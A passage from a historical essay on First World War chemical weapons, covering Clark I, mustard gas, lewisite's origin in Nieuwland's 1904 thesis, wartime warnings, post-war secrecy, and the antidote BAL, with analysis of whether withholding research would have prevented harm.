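Much of the work took place outside the institute, in the dye companies' own laboratories, which made and tested hundreds of potentially lethal compounds. In 1916 the German gas programme still depended heavily on the companies' skill and initiative. That year the eight main dye makers formed a loose alliance to share technical experience and limit competition with one another. They were thinking of both war work and the competition they expected from foreign rivals after the war.

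### A compound from 1878

The German chemists August Michaelis and Wilhelm La Coste first made the compound later called Clark I in 1878, and for almost forty years it interested only academic chemists. It predates compound 606 by 29 years, so it cannot have come out of Ehrlich's search for a syphilis drug. Although Clark I was not a medicine turned into a poison, the German dye and drug industry had gained much of its experience with arsenicals and their effects on the body by making medicines.

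Clark I would have been hard to stop early, because in 1878 there was no particular reason to single it out, and by 1917, when there was, it had been in the literature for a generation. Neither Ehrlich nor Höchst could have prevented the weapon by withholding Salvarsan.

The German army became interested in arsenicals because masks had improved. By 1917 a well-trained soldier with a good mask had a fair chance of surviving chlorine and phosgene, and both sides were looking for something that would get past the mask. German researchers tested hundreds of arsenicals and chose Clark I. They expected it to penetrate Allied masks and cause so much irritation that soldiers would pull them off, leaving them unprotected against a lethal gas that the artillery would fire at the same position. The Germans called such irritants *Maskenbrecher*, or mask breakers.

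In mid-1917 Haber regarded arsenicals and sulphur compounds as the key to a new gas offensive, though he warned the High Command that the advantage would not last. The sulphur compound was mustard gas, which despite its name is an oily liquid that burns and blisters the skin. Both weapons appeared in July 1917, the arsenical Clark I in shells marked with a blue cross and mustard gas in shells marked with a yellow one. German artillery officers welcomed Blue Cross, which in theory solved their biggest problem.

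German companies made about 8,000 tons of Blue Cross arsenicals, including Clark I, in 1917 and 1918. The artillery fired millions of Blue Cross shells, but they caused relatively few Allied casualties. Johnson calls the effects "negligible" and cites the historian Albert Palazzo, who judged Blue Cross "one of the great gas fiascoes of the war".

Germany introduced mustard gas in the same month as Blue Cross and made a similar quantity, a little under 8,000 tons. British casualty clearing stations admitted about 161,000 gas casualties between July 1917 and November 1918, and mustard gas caused 77 per cent of them. Blue Cross, phosgene and every other gas that the Germans were using together caused the remaining 23 per cent.

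Before July 1917 the two weapons must have looked about equally promising. Haber had placed his hopes in both families of compounds, and he had Germany's largest gas research centre, the results of animal tests and two years of experience at the front. If he could not tell which would fail, a diplomat or a company director could hardly have done so. Someone deciding what to restrict in June 1917 would have had good reason to put Clark I near the top of the list, but restricting it would have prevented rather little harm.

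"Negligible" may be slightly too harsh a description of Blue Cross. The Germans used it in the bombardment that opened their offensive of March 1918, in which more than a million of the 3.2 million rounds fired were gas shells. British masks generally protected the men, but wearing them for hours was exhausting and made it harder to move and communicate. Some of this effect should be attributed to Blue Cross, but it is difficult to say how much, because the bombardment also included lethal gas, which would have forced the men to wear masks anyway.

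The Germans kept making Blue Cross long after its disappointing first results, probably in part because they were short of high explosives. A large munitions programme begun in 1916 had called for many more shells than they had explosives to fill, so they relied increasingly on chemical shells. Filling shells with an arsenical that worked badly could still seem better than having fewer shells, especially once the factories were producing it.

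### How long the Allies took to catch up

Allied factories had made barely a hundred tons of arsenicals by the Armistice, about one ton for every eighty that Germany made. The Allies did not start until 1918 and had much less experience with this kind of chemistry. They may also have cared less about copying Blue Cross, since mustard gas was the more urgent problem.

The Allies found mustard gas harder to produce than to identify. Harold Hartley, a British gas officer, learned of a new German shell on 13 July 1917. He found unexploded shells and had their contents analysed, and chemists compared the results with an entry in Beilstein, the standard reference work on organic compounds. By 16 July the British had identified the substance. France did not have its own supply until the summer of 1918, and British mass production began only that September, fourteen months after the first attack.

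Identifying the weapon took three days with a published handbook, but manufacturing it took about a year or more. The few weeks Burroughs Wellcome needed to make Salvarsan are therefore too optimistic a guide to how quickly a rival could catch up. A drug company could supply patients from a fairly small plant, but an army wanted thousands of tons. According to Johnson, Bayer alone made 6,709 tons of mustard gas, nearly twice as much as Britain, France and the United States together.

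The Allies also needed months to obtain simpler gases. The British military knew so little about Britain's chemical industry that it took two months after Ypres to find a supplier of chlorine. France had relied on Germany for chlorine before the war and had to build new plants. It had ten by 1917. Germany's peacetime industry gave it a lead of only months or a year or so, and its opponents knew what they had to build.

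Controlling existing factories and skills would thus have been more effective than controlling knowledge, but the factories and skills were also much harder to give up. A government that wanted to limit them before 1914 would have had to restrict the factories that supplied most of the world's dyes and its best treatment for syphilis, when none of them had yet made a weapon. No German government had a motive to try. Foreign governments might have had one, but they bought the dyes and medicines and had let their own industries fall behind.

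Individual companies sometimes refused. BASF would not make mustard gas, though it supplied materials for it. Bayer made most of Germany's mustard gas but refused to load it into shells at its own works because of the danger, so separate plants filled them. These refusals, which resemble the one over explosives in August 1914, changed where the work took place and may well have spared some workers from injury, but the army still got mustard gas.

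The Allies wanted a weapon like Blue Cross despite its disappointing performance. The British had made a similar mistake in 1916, when they developed cyanide gases because they expected the Germans to use them. The Germans had rejected these gases as ineffective. In 1918 the British were developing adamsite, which they hoped would get through German masks in 1919, as Clark I had been supposed to get through British masks.

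## Warnings given during the war and the answers to them

Shortly before the chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915, at least two German soldiers deserted to the French and described the planned attack. One of them, from the 51st Reserve Division, told the French 11th Division that the Germans had buried cylinders of chlorine in their trenches, according to Gilinsky (2010), a contributor to an online forum on the war. Jones notes in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* that the deserters had crude gas masks to show. Air reconnaissance had also spotted the cylinders, according to EBSCO.

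The French generals discounted the warnings and did not alert their troops. Gerhard Kaiser quotes a reply in which headquarters told field commanders that "this whole gas story" could not be taken seriously. The British also knew of the preparations for several days but assumed the attempt would fail.

Jones attributes the disbelief to the poor record of chemical weapons until then. British and Indian troops had not noticed the German irritant shells of October 1914. It was reasonable to expect little from the next attempt, but the earlier failures involved irritants and gave almost no evidence of what a lethal gas released in bulk would do. The Germans also waited weeks for the right wind, and the delay may have made the deserters seem less reliable.

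Taking the warning seriously would probably have saved lives, because even simple precautions helped. Two days after the first attack, Canadian troops with improvised protection faced another chlorine cloud and lost little ground.

In 1930 General Ferry, who had commanded the 11th Division, named one of the deserters, Jäger, in an article and accused the French generals of failing to protect their men. A German court then tried Jäger for betraying the attack and in December 1932 sentenced him to ten years' penal servitude. According to the news report *Ypres Gas Attack*, Jäger claimed that he had only strayed into the French lines and that the French had worked out the rest themselves. The prosecution argued that the French had used the information to reduce their losses. The troops had no masks on 22 April, which fits Ferry's account better than the prosecution's.

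### Warnings inside the German command

Some Germans warned that the Allies would respond with gas of their own. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, a senior commander on the Western Front, worried before Ypres that the Allies would retaliate in kind and that the prevailing westerly winds would favour them. Rudolf Binding, a German officer, wrote in his diary two days after the attack that "the entire world will rage about it first and then imitate us".

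The attack's advocates believed that the Allies lacked the chemical industry to retaliate. But Britain released chlorine at Loos in September 1915 and went on to make about 150 of the war's 220 gas-cloud attacks, compared with Germany's 50, which bore out Rupprecht's warnings about both retaliation and the wind.

Fritz Haber gave a more precise warning in 1917, when he proposed mustard gas to the High Command, which wanted to forestall the Allied attacks it expected that summer. He is said to have advised using the gas only if Germany was certain of winning within a year. After that, he expected the Allies to be making their own in bulk, and Germany would not have enough cloth to replace contaminated uniforms. Haber called the position Germany would then be in "hopeless", according to Friedrich's *Fritz Haber at one hundred fifty*.

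The High Command used mustard gas anyway, in July 1917. The Allies took about a year or more to produce their own, so Haber's estimate of the time available was very accurate.

It is harder to say whether the consequences he feared followed. Jones judges that the German army was already beaten in the field, and the population starving under the blockade, before Allied chemical weapons could have been decisive. He also thinks that those weapons would have overwhelmed Germany in 1919, since by November 1918 American plants could make 1,600 tonnes of chemical agents a month. Germany escaped the worst of the retaliation only because it was defeated first. Meanwhile, mustard gas had served the Germans well in retreat, causing up to 4,000 British casualties a week in September and October 1918.

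Better evidence might have persuaded the French generals in 1915, who did not believe the deserters, but it would probably have made little difference to the German command in 1917. General Erich Ludendorff, who by then largely directed the German war effort, heard the forecast from Haber, the man best placed to make it. Ludendorff seems to have accepted the risk because he hoped to win in time. Only someone with the authority to refuse the weapon could have stopped its use. Haber lacked that authority, and he wanted gas warfare to continue so that Germany could use its lead while it lasted. He never expressed regret for his part.

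### Clara Immerwahr and Hermann Staudinger

Haber's first wife, the chemist Clara Immerwahr, died by suicide soon after the Ypres attack, at the time of a gathering at their home to celebrate it and his promotion. Many popular accounts treat her death as a protest. TU Freiberg's *A Woman Says No* repeats a version in which she condemned poison gas as a perversion of science and killed herself when Haber was about to leave for the Eastern Front.

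Friedrich doubts this story. He traces its popularity to a 1993 book by Gerit von Leitner, which he criticises for using sources selectively or not citing them. He points to a letter Immerwahr wrote three and a half months before her death to Setsuro Tamaru, a Japanese chemist who had worked with Haber. Tamaru had complained bitterly about the war. She replied that she was too ignorant of foreign affairs to answer him properly, and wrote that she wanted to be useful to her country and was looking after 57 poor children. Letters that the physicist Lise Meitner and another acquaintance, Edith Hahn, wrote soon after Immerwahr's death suggest that she felt neglected by her husband.

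This evidence has limits too. The letter to Tamaru predates Ypres by about three months, so it cannot show what Immerwahr thought of the attack. *Zur Ehe von Fritz Haber und Clara Immerwahr*, a study of the marriage from a psychotherapist's point of view, objects that Johannes Jaenicke, who planned an early biography of Haber, dismissed whatever damaged Haber's reputation. Friedrich himself includes the horrors of chemical warfare among several likely causes of her despair, along with Haber's affairs and the deaths of two close friends. Nobody knows her motive, so it would be wrong to count her death as a warning.

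In 1917 and 1918, Hermann Staudinger, a German chemist who taught in Zurich, published calculations of how much power each of the main industrial countries drew from coal. By this measure, American industry had more than twice the power of Germany's, which implied that Germany was unlikely to win a long war once the United States had joined it. He also wrote to Haber that chemists would in future have a duty to point out the dangers of modern technology. Haber accused him of having attacked Germany from behind in its hour of greatest need, which did not address whether Staudinger was right.

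In *La technique moderne et la guerre* (1919), Staudinger argued that the natural scarcity of poisons and the ingredients of explosives had once limited how much people could destroy, but that modern industry had removed this limit. Industry could make poisons more cheaply than many dyes and medicines, he wrote, and even the weakest country could easily produce them. He concluded that countries could no longer rely on armies for protection, only on trust between nations.

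Some of this was overstated. Even France and Britain had been slow to produce mustard gas. Staudinger also wrongly suggested in a footnote that gas injuries at the front might have started the recent influenza epidemic.

By the mid-1920s Staudinger had changed his mind about gas, largely because of casualty statistics published since the war. In *Rapport technique sur la guerre chimique*, he called gas no more inhumane than older weapons and saw no justification for a special ban on its use in war. He still wanted to protect people behind the front from gas and every other kind of attack. He also explained that a translator had made his earlier article harsher than he intended by turning the German word for "disastrous" into "criminal".

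### The Red Cross appeal of February 1918

On 8 February 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to the warring governments to agree immediately to give up gas. It also sent copies of the appeal to neutral heads of state, religious leaders and the press. Until then the committee had concentrated on helping the victims of war. By objecting to a weapon, it entered a dispute in which each side blamed the other.

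The full text, the ICRC's *World War I* (1918), contains two predictions. The first is that an army facing gas would have to use it too and would then try to outdo the enemy, in a "race to invent the deadliest and the cruellest methods". This already fairly described the previous three years, and the development of lewisite later in 1918 fits it well. The committee also feared that new poisons would wipe out every living creature over wide areas behind the lines, but this did not happen before the Armistice.

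The first official response in the British Parliament was discouraging. Lord Robert Cecil, speaking for the Foreign Office on 14 February, had not yet received the appeal and promised to consult Britain's allies. When a member urged him not to let the army give up gas while the enemy used it, he answered that this was "entirely a military question" (Hansard, 1918).

In March, two leaders of the committee, Édouard Naville and Frédéric Ferrière, went to Paris. President Raymond Poincaré told them that the Allies would declare an end to their use of gas if the Central Powers did the same. The Allied governments confirmed in May that they would accept an agreement in principle, but blamed Germany for starting chemical warfare. The German government's reply reached Geneva only on 12 September. According to the ICRC, it recalled Germany's support for the 1899 ban and blamed the Allies. No agreement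 followed, but Staudinger was a little unfair to complain in 1919 that the appeal had drawn no response.

Naville and Ferrière had also approached the Allies in private. In February, the American chargé d'affaires in Switzerland, also named Wilson, cabled Washington with a confidential message from them to President Woodrow Wilson. They urged the Allies to accept the appeal without a day's delay, provided the Central Powers did too. They saw "no probability" that the Central Powers would agree, but promised the Allies "an immense moral victory". Perhaps they thought this was the quickest way to get at least one acceptance. The message was still an awkward one for a neutral body to send, and The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that both sides came to question the committee's motives.

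These governments accepted that gas was a terrible weapon and that the race was getting worse, but they overrode the warning, and the timing made this easy. In February, Germany had mustard gas and was weeks away from a major offensive. By September the Allies had it too, and American production was growing. There was probably no month in 1918 when both sides would have gained by stopping, and neither trusted the other to keep an agreement.

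### "The enemy will do it anyway" and "gas will shorten the war"

From 1915 both sides defended their use of gas as retaliation. Five days after the first chlorine attack, the British cabinet told Lord Kitchener, the war minister, to "use anything he could get invented". The Red Cross committee accepted much of this reasoning, conceding that an army attacked with gas could not refuse to use it when its existence was at stake.

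The argument is much weaker as a defence of the first large attack, because the Germans had expected that the Allies could not reply. Haber later pointed out that French troops had fired grenades containing a toxic irritant as early as August 1914, and Friedrich reports that historians have confirmed this. The grenades had little effect. Britain had adopted a tear gas in January 1915, but in April its government was still considering whether using it would be legal. The Allies might have gone on to use lethal gas even if Germany had not used it first, but these early efforts are poor evidence that they would have done so within months.

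Haber also argued that gas would break the trench deadlock and so save many soldiers from being killed by artillery and machine guns. This could work only if one side won before the other found protection or made its own gas. Harold Hartley, the British gas officer, later estimated that British troops had protection within three weeks of Ypres. The war lasted another three and a half years. Haber's caution in 1917 rested on the same condition, so he evidently understood how easily the argument could fail.

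### Was gas more humane than shells?

The claim that gas was humane persisted after the war. Winford Lee Lewis, the American chemist who developed lewisite, defended his work in a 1922 speech, while diplomats were trying to ban chemical weapons. A conference committee had called chemical warfare a "cruel, unfair, and improper use of science". Lewis replied, "So is all warfare." *The Scientists Who Created America's War Gases* (Emery, 2016) adds that James Conant, who also worked on lewisite, likewise thought gas no less humane than other weapons. Lewis's reply is hard to refute, but it would excuse any weapon, and it gives no reason to think that gas caused less suffering than the alternatives.

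The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane was injured by chlorine while working on early masks and wounded in action shortly afterwards. He called the pain from gas "utterly negligible" compared with that of a badly infected shell wound. He gave his highest praise to tear gas, which worked without causing lasting injury. Sir John French, the British commander in France, had seen the victims of chlorine, and in May 1915 he rejected suggestions in the German press that it merely disabled men or killed them painlessly. He reported that many of those who reached hospital died "a painful and lingering death" (Scientific American's *This Week in World War I* reprints the passage).

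Defenders of gas argued, mainly from statistics, that it killed a much smaller share of its casualties than bullets or shrapnel did. Britain officially listed 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed, of whom 6,062, or 3.3 per cent, died. An American magazine article of 1935 claimed that 24 per cent of US soldiers hit by bullets or shrapnel had died, against 2 per cent of those gassed.

A low percentage can also come from counting many lightly injured men. More than 2,500 British soldiers went to hospital as gas cases after their own side's attack at Loos, and Jones reports that two-thirds of them were more frightened than badly hurt. Nearly nine-tenths of British gas cases date from July 1917 or later, when the men had good masks and mustard gas caused most cases, injuring far more people than it killed. The 3.3 per cent is therefore a poor measure of the danger of chlorine or phosgene to unprotected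 men.

The official count of deaths was also incomplete. According to The Trench, documents declassified later showed that the official statistics left out whole categories of victims, and nobody at the time had figures on long-term effects. Estimates of all gas deaths in the war range from about 18,000 (Jones) to 90,000 (Fitzgerald), so any precise death rate is somewhat doubtful.

Some deaths that gas helped to cause would also have been recorded as caused by other weapons. Fitzgerald notes that the German command first saw gas as a way to drive men out of their trenches so that bullets and shells could kill them. A soldier who fled a gas cloud and was then shot dead would be counted as a bullet death, making gas look less deadly relative to bullets in the statistics.

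British army figures also leave out civilians, who lacked an army's training and equipment. Fitzgerald puts the official count of civilian gas casualties at about 5,200 but thinks the true number was much higher. In July 1917 the Germans bombarded the French town of Armentières with mustard gas while civilians were still living there, many of them elderly and unable or unwilling to leave. About 13 per cent of the civilian casualties died (86 of 675), compared with about 4 per cent of the soldiers admitted to British clearing stations after the first mustard gas bombardment earlier that month (95 of 2,143).

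## Lewisite, from a 1904 thesis to a factory in 1918

In 1903 Julius Nieuwland, a young priest studying for a doctorate in chemistry at the Catholic University of America in Washington, made a black, gummy substance with a penetrating smell. It made him so ill that he spent several days in hospital, and he gave up the experiment. He reported it the next year in one paragraph of his thesis, which described the product as "extremely poisonous", according to the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993). Nieuwland became a professor at Notre Dame and helped to develop synthetic rubber. Joel Vilensky, an anatomist who has written much of the modern history of lewisite, writes in Notre Dame Magazine that there is no evidence Nieuwland worked on the substance again. Nobody else seems to have worked on it for fourteen years.

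Nieuwland stopped because the substance had hurt him. He probably did not foresee a weapon, and he had no more reason to than the chemists who first made Clark I in 1878. His paragraph was also useful as a warning to any chemist who tried the same experiment.

### From laboratory to factory

The Bureau of Mines knew about poisonous gases from its work on mine safety, and in February 1917, two months before the United States entered the war, it offered to help the military. It first worked on gas masks. By May it could draw on laboratories at 21 universities, three companies and three government agencies, and in July it set up a central laboratory at American University in Washington. Patrick Coffey writes in a 2014 HistoryNet article that the campus had one building at the start of the war and 153 at the end, and that nobody seems to have asked whether the country needed poison gases of its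 own.

Villanova University's *The Chemist's War* describes how the American Chemical Society took a census of chemists in 1917 so that the armed forces could use their skills. By July 1918 more than 1,900 scientists and technicians were working on chemical warfare, in what Fitzgerald calls the largest research programme the American government had yet run.

One of them was Winford Lee Lewis, a chemistry professor from Northwestern University. He led a unit at Catholic University looking for new war gases, especially arsenicals. In April 1918 John Griffin, who had been Nieuwland's adviser there, suggested that Lewis read the old thesis. Vilensky and Pandy Sinish give this date in a 2005 article, also on HistoryNet. Coffey puts Lewis's work in early 1917, but that is hard to reconcile with Emery's account, in which Lewis came to Washington only that autumn.

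Lewis's first attempts to refine Nieuwland's black tar into a weapon caused violent explosions, but he eventually obtained an oily liquid that blistered the skin and damaged the eyes and lungs. He always insisted that this was not the substance Nieuwland had made. He wanted the credit, so he was hardly impartial, but he had certainly done a good deal of work that was not in the thesis.

In May the job of producing lewisite in bulk went to James Conant, a young Harvard chemist who had already worked out a manufacturing process for mustard gas. Conant knew how badly a process could go wrong outside the laboratory. Shortly before America entered the war, he and two friends had tried to manufacture an ordinary commercial chemical. They burned down their first building, and a fire at the second killed three people, including one of the friends.

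German dye companies had offered their idle plant to the German army in 1914, but American companies were reluctant to make poison gas. The work was dangerous, and their only customer, the government, would stop buying when the war ended. The US Army therefore built its own plants. For lewisite it took over a disused car factory at Willoughby, Ohio, near Cleveland. James Conant arrived in Cleveland on 20 July 1918, according to Jennet Conant's *The Deadliest Weapon of War That Was Never Actually Used*. The factory had no working water supply or sewer, and workmen had to replace most of the wiring. By November the site had 542 soldiers and 22 officers, and the plant had reached full production, which Vilensky and Sinish put at ten tons a day. According to Emery, it took six months to go from improvised laboratory equipment to industrial output.

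Lewisite was a small part of American gas production. According to Distillations, ten American facilities with more than 10,000 workers were making over 140 tons of gas a day by the end of the war, more than Germany, Britain and France combined. That is well above the 1,600 tonnes a month that Jones gives, probably because capacity or products were counted differently.

The army tried to keep lewisite secret. To mislead German spies, it ordered Lewis to stop work at Catholic University on the pretext that the compound was useless, while other chemists continued the work at American University. The soldiers at Willoughby called the plant "the mousetrap" because nobody posted there could leave until the war ended. They received their mail through a post office box in Cleveland and told curious townspeople that they were working on a formula for rubber.

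An accident in Washington nearly exposed the secret in August 1918. Lewisite escaped from the American University site and drifted over the porch of former senator Nathan Scott, who was sitting there with his wife and sister-in-law. All three got indoors with burning eyes and throats. The next day's *Washington Post* reported the army's cover story, that soldiers had been experimenting with what was said to be German mustard gas, and the story seems to have worked.

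### The 150 tons

Many accounts say that 150 tons of lewisite ended up at the bottom of the Atlantic. The Institute of Medicine, citing three earlier histories, reports that about this much was on its way to Europe at the Armistice and that the vessel "was sunk at sea". Vilensky writes in Notre Dame Magazine that the 150 tons were still in Ohio when the war ended, and that a military train then took them to the coast for dumping. After a year or more of further research, he was still unsure. His 2005 article with Sinish gives both accounts, along with estimates as low as a few tons and a claim that the plant never produced anything.

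The participants disagreed too. According to Coffey, Lewis claimed the plant had made 3,000 tons, while Conant remembered only pilot runs. At ten tons a day, 3,000 tons would have taken 300 days, and the army had occupied the site for less than four months. The army had ordered 3,000 tons for the spring of 1919, so Lewis may have confused the order with the output. Conant's account is harder to dismiss because he was in charge of production. In 1957 workmen digging at the old factory found several laboratory bottles of lewisite, which show that some was there but are consistent with either pilot runs or full production.

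The figure of 150 tons is possible, since it equals fifteen days of production at the full rate. But a ship in the middle of the Atlantic on 11 November would have had to load its cargo in October or the first days of November, when the plant had barely reached that rate. The story of a train after the Armistice is therefore more plausible. In Coffey's detailed version, the train carried 364 drums of 55 gallons each to Baltimore, and the drums were dumped at sea 50 miles offshore. Lewisite is nearly twice as dense as water, so that many full drums would hold roughly 150 tons. This match gives the story some support, although somebody may have calculated one figure from the other.

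None of these accounts cites a production record. Gussman (2006) explains in *Weapon of Self-Destruction*, a review of Vilensky's book on lewisite, that the government sealed the relevant files after the September 2001 attacks, so Vilensky could not establish how much the army had. The army probably dumped some lewisite at sea, and 150 tons is a reasonable guess at the amount.

### If Nieuwland had left the paragraph out

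Lewisite looks like a good case for withholding dangerous findings. Nieuwland, then a student, published one paragraph about a poison in his 1904 thesis, and in 1918 an army chemist used that paragraph to make a weapon. If Nieuwland had left it out, perhaps nobody would have made the weapon.

But Griffin knew about the substance because it had put his student in hospital, and he would presumably have remembered that even if the thesis had never mentioned it. Nieuwland was also still teaching chemistry, and he would probably have answered the army's questions, since he later defended gas as a humane weapon.

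Gussman writes instead that a librarian remembered the thesis. An omission from the thesis would then have been more effective, because a librarian would probably have known only what Nieuwland had written down. But Vilensky's own articles credit the adviser, and Emery writes that a professor told Lewis about the thesis, so Gussman's version is less likely.

Lewis found the thesis partly by luck, because his unit was working at the university where Nieuwland had written it and where people remembered the accident. Publication alone had attracted no attention in fourteen years. The written account let Lewis repeat the experiment without relying on another man's memory, which saved him some time, but probably no more than a few weeks.

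If Griffin had also forgotten the episode, Lewis's unit would still have been searching for poisonous arsenicals, with a large government programme behind it. Vilensky and Sinish estimate that more than a tenth of all American chemists eventually took part in chemical warfare research. German chemists also made lewisite, tested it and rejected it, according to Gussman, and there is no sign that they had read Nieuwland's thesis. Neither Gussman nor Vilensky and Sinish date the German work, so we can't use it to estimate how quickly the Americans would have found lewisite on their own. It is still good evidence that chemists could find lewisite without Nieuwland's help.

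Adamsite, an irritant, is a second example. Germany and the United States developed it separately. Some accounts date Heinrich Wieland's work on it to as early as 1915. It is named after the American chemist Roger Adams, who, like Conant, led a research group at American University.

The two discoveries were not entirely a coincidence. Adams had spent 1912 and 1913 in Germany, partly in Emil Fischer's laboratory in Berlin and partly with Richard Willstätter in nearby Dahlem (Tarbell and Tarbell, *Roger Adams*, 1982). Fischer and Willstätter both went on to help the German gas programme. American and German chemists had learned from the same people and were now searching the same family of compounds for the same purpose, so it would have been surprising if they had never found the same substance. Withholding one result does little when the methods that produced it are already common knowledge.

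An omission might have delayed lewisite, and a delay could have been valuable if the war had continued. The army wanted the weapon for an offensive in the spring of 1919, and if Lewis had started three or four months later, it might well not have been ready. But the war ended before anyone could use lewisite, so a delay would have spared only the people injured in American laboratories and factories.

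Leaving out the paragraph would also have done little harm, since nobody has pointed to a medical or industrial benefit that came from it before 1918. A ban on arsenical research, by contrast, would have deprived syphilis patients of Salvarsan. A precaution that does almost no harm can be worth taking even if it will probably fail. But as with Clark I, nobody could have singled out the paragraph in advance, and a rule covering every poisonous by-product would also have withheld warnings that chemists needed to avoid being poisoned.

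The Institute of Medicine points out that the danger that made Nieuwland stop was what attracted Lewis. A problem with safety warnings is that they inform people who want to cause harm as well as people who want to avoid it. But in 1918 the only people in America in a position to act on this warning worked for the government. The government supplied the laboratories, the factory and the soldiers to run it. It could have called off the project at any stage, and it is much harder to see how Nieuwland could have stopped it.

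### Post-war publicity and the 1921 paper

The Americans kept lewisite secret throughout the war, then began to boast about it. On 20 April 1919 the *New York Times* published an article about a secret compound "72 times deadlier" than mustard gas. According to the extracts in Sunday Magazine's *Our Super-Poison Gas*, one drop on the hand would kill a man within hours, and the factory's daily output of ten tons was slightly more than enough to depopulate Manhattan. In May the Department of the Interior displayed a vial of lewisite in Washington as the deadliest poison ever known. The *Washington Post* then reported that a day's production could kill all four million people in Manhattan, which actually had about 2.3 million. By 1923 a San Francisco newspaper was reporting that nothing would grow for at least two years on ground lewisite had touched.

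The army already had evidence against some of this. George Temple, who ran the motor workshop at the American University site, had volunteered to have a drop of lewisite put on his forearm. It did not kill him, but it caused huge, painful blisters that took eight weeks to heal, and he still had the scar almost fifty years later. The comparison with mustard gas was also far off. In a table that Fitzgerald compiled from a military medical textbook, lewisite is only about a quarter more lethal than mustard gas over a ten-minute exposure.

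The Chemical Warfare Service, the army branch that took over gas research in June 1918, may have welcomed the exaggeration. Many regular officers detested gas, and a bill in Congress, backed by the War Department, would have shrunk the service and put it under the army's engineers. A secret weapon that could supposedly empty a city was a good argument for keeping the service. It became a permanent part of the army in July 1920.

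In 1921 two British scientists published a paper on lewisite in a chemistry journal, which ended the American secret. General Amos Fries, who had run American gas operations in France and later headed the Chemical Warfare Service, called the publication unfortunate because he thought it had made a highly secret compound known throughout the world. Vilensky and Sinish add that the paper may have helped Japan and Germany learn about lewisite and work out how to manufacture it.

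For Germany this is doubtful, because German chemists had already made the compound and decided against it. The concern is more reasonable for Japan, which later produced lewisite, although there is no direct evidence that Japanese chemists learned of it from the British paper. They could also have learned of it elsewhere. Fries made his complaint in *Chemical Warfare*, a popular book he wrote with Major C. J. West. A 1922 newspaper notice, Papers Past's *Dew of Death*, credited that book with giving details of the substance for the first time. Lewis was publishing on his wartime research by 1923.

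The American policy was therefore inconsistent, because the army wanted to keep the chemistry secret while letting everyone know how powerful lewisite was. A foreign government that read about the deadliest poison in the world had a strong reason to find out what it was. The army would have had a better chance of keeping lewisite obscure if it had described it publicly as a disappointing experiment, as it had to Lewis at Catholic University.

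Secrecy also held back medical research. Civilian scientists usually publish their results and follow up surprising ones, even when these have little to do with the original question. The Institute of Medicine argues that military control from 1918 discouraged this and left a "stunted" literature on the long-term effects of mustard gas and lewisite. But secrecy was not the only problem. In 1928 an army doctor, Harry Gilchrist, openly published a careful study of the lasting harm done by war gases, and the army's 1941 manual for treating gas casualties still omitted his findings.

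### Military value and later production

In 1918 lewisite seemed to improve on mustard gas in two ways. It caused pain at once, so enemy soldiers would stop fighting, whereas mustard gas could take hours to take effect. It also broke down sooner, so attacking troops could move more safely into ground the enemy had abandoned.

The first advantage proved to be a defect in American tests during the Second World War. People who were awake and able to move felt the pain and quickly left the area or protected themselves. Mustard gas gave no such warning, so soldiers were likely to stay in it for longer. The testers also found it very difficult to achieve an effective concentration of lewisite vapour. Gussman lists lewisite's tendency to break down in water, the source of its second advantage, among its chief drawbacks.

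The army might have learned much of this in 1918 if it had tested lewisite under realistic conditions before ordering thousands of tons. Its chemists had tested the agent on dogs and goats tied to stakes in a field, so they could not see that a soldier would walk away. The Americans expected too much of lewisite, as Haber had of Clark I the year before.

Vilensky and Sinish are not entirely consistent about when the Americans realised their mistake. Their 2005 article says that military opinion rated lewisite as at least equal to mustard gas until 1943. But *The Dew of Death* (2004) says that American planners knew it was unsuited to the battlefield and that the country made vast quantities anyway. Both could be true if some planners had doubts before the army as a whole accepted them. Lewisite's public reputation lasted longer still. When Lewis died in 1943, *Time* called it one of the deadliest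 weapons of chemical warfare.

*Mechanistic understanding of the toxic effects of arsenic and warfare arsenicals* lists the United States, Germany, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union as producers of lewisite in the Second World War. The United States made about 20,000 tons between 1940 and 1943, more than a hundred times the disputed output of Willoughby, but never used it in combat and later dumped most of it at sea. The Soviet Union dumped about 20,000 tons in Arctic waters in the late 1940s and the 1950s.

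Japan used lewisite and mustard gas in China during most of the Second World War. Vilensky and Sinish report that more than 3,500 Chinese died in October 1941 after a suspected lewisite attack in the Yangtze valley. Gussman writes that the war's only lewisite casualties were factory workers and soldiers in tests. That cannot be right if the reports from China are even partly accurate, and it omits the concentration camp prisoners on whom German researchers tested lewisite. Iraq is suspected of using lewisite against Iran in the 1980s.

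These later cases include most of the harm that lewisite may have done to enemies or prisoners. Leaving Nieuwland's paragraph out of the thesis in 1904 would have prevented that harm only if it had kept lewisite from several governments for more than thirty years, while each of them employed chemists to look for such compounds. Most of these governments also had mustard gas, so some of the victims would probably have suffered from that instead.

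### British anti-lewisite

The threat of lewisite led biochemists at Oxford to develop an antidote during the Second World War, British anti-lewisite (BAL), now also known as dimercaprol. Arsenic poisons the body partly by attaching to sulphur-containing groups that cells need. The Oxford group looked for a substance that would bind the arsenic instead, so that the body could excrete it in urine. BAL was the most effective and least toxic of the several compounds they tried, according to *Dimercaprol (BAL)*, a recent study of the drug's chemistry.

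BAL worked on the skin and eyes as an ointment and inside the body as an injection. Vilensky reports that every American infantryman in the war carried a tube of the ointment. BAL also made lewisite less attractive as a weapon than mustard gas, because armies had no equally good treatment for mustard gas. The Oxford scientists Rudolph Peters, Lloyd Stocken and Robert Thompson described their discovery in *Nature* in 1945.

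Doctors soon found that BAL could remove other metals, including mercury, gold and lead. In 1948 the pathologist John Cumings proposed it for Wilson's disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the brain and liver and patients gradually lose control of their movements. Cumings had just established that copper was involved, and he reasoned that removing the excess might help. According to *Penicillamine Neurotoxicity*, his later observations supported the idea, as did those of Derek Denny-Brown and Huntington Porter in Boston. Some patients recovered remarkably well. Denny-Brown later gave up the copper theory but kept recommending the drug.

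BAL was unpleasant and fairly toxic. *The Role of Zinc in the Treatment of Wilson's Disease* recounts that in 1956 the British doctor John Walshe introduced penicillamine, a less toxic oral drug for Wilson's disease. In the late 1950s, Soviet and Chinese researchers developed two water-soluble relatives of BAL to treat metal poisoning. These two drugs and BAL have been the main metal-binding drugs for arsenic and mercury poisoning for more than half a century, according to *The role of chelation in the treatment of arsenic and mercury poisoning (2013)*.

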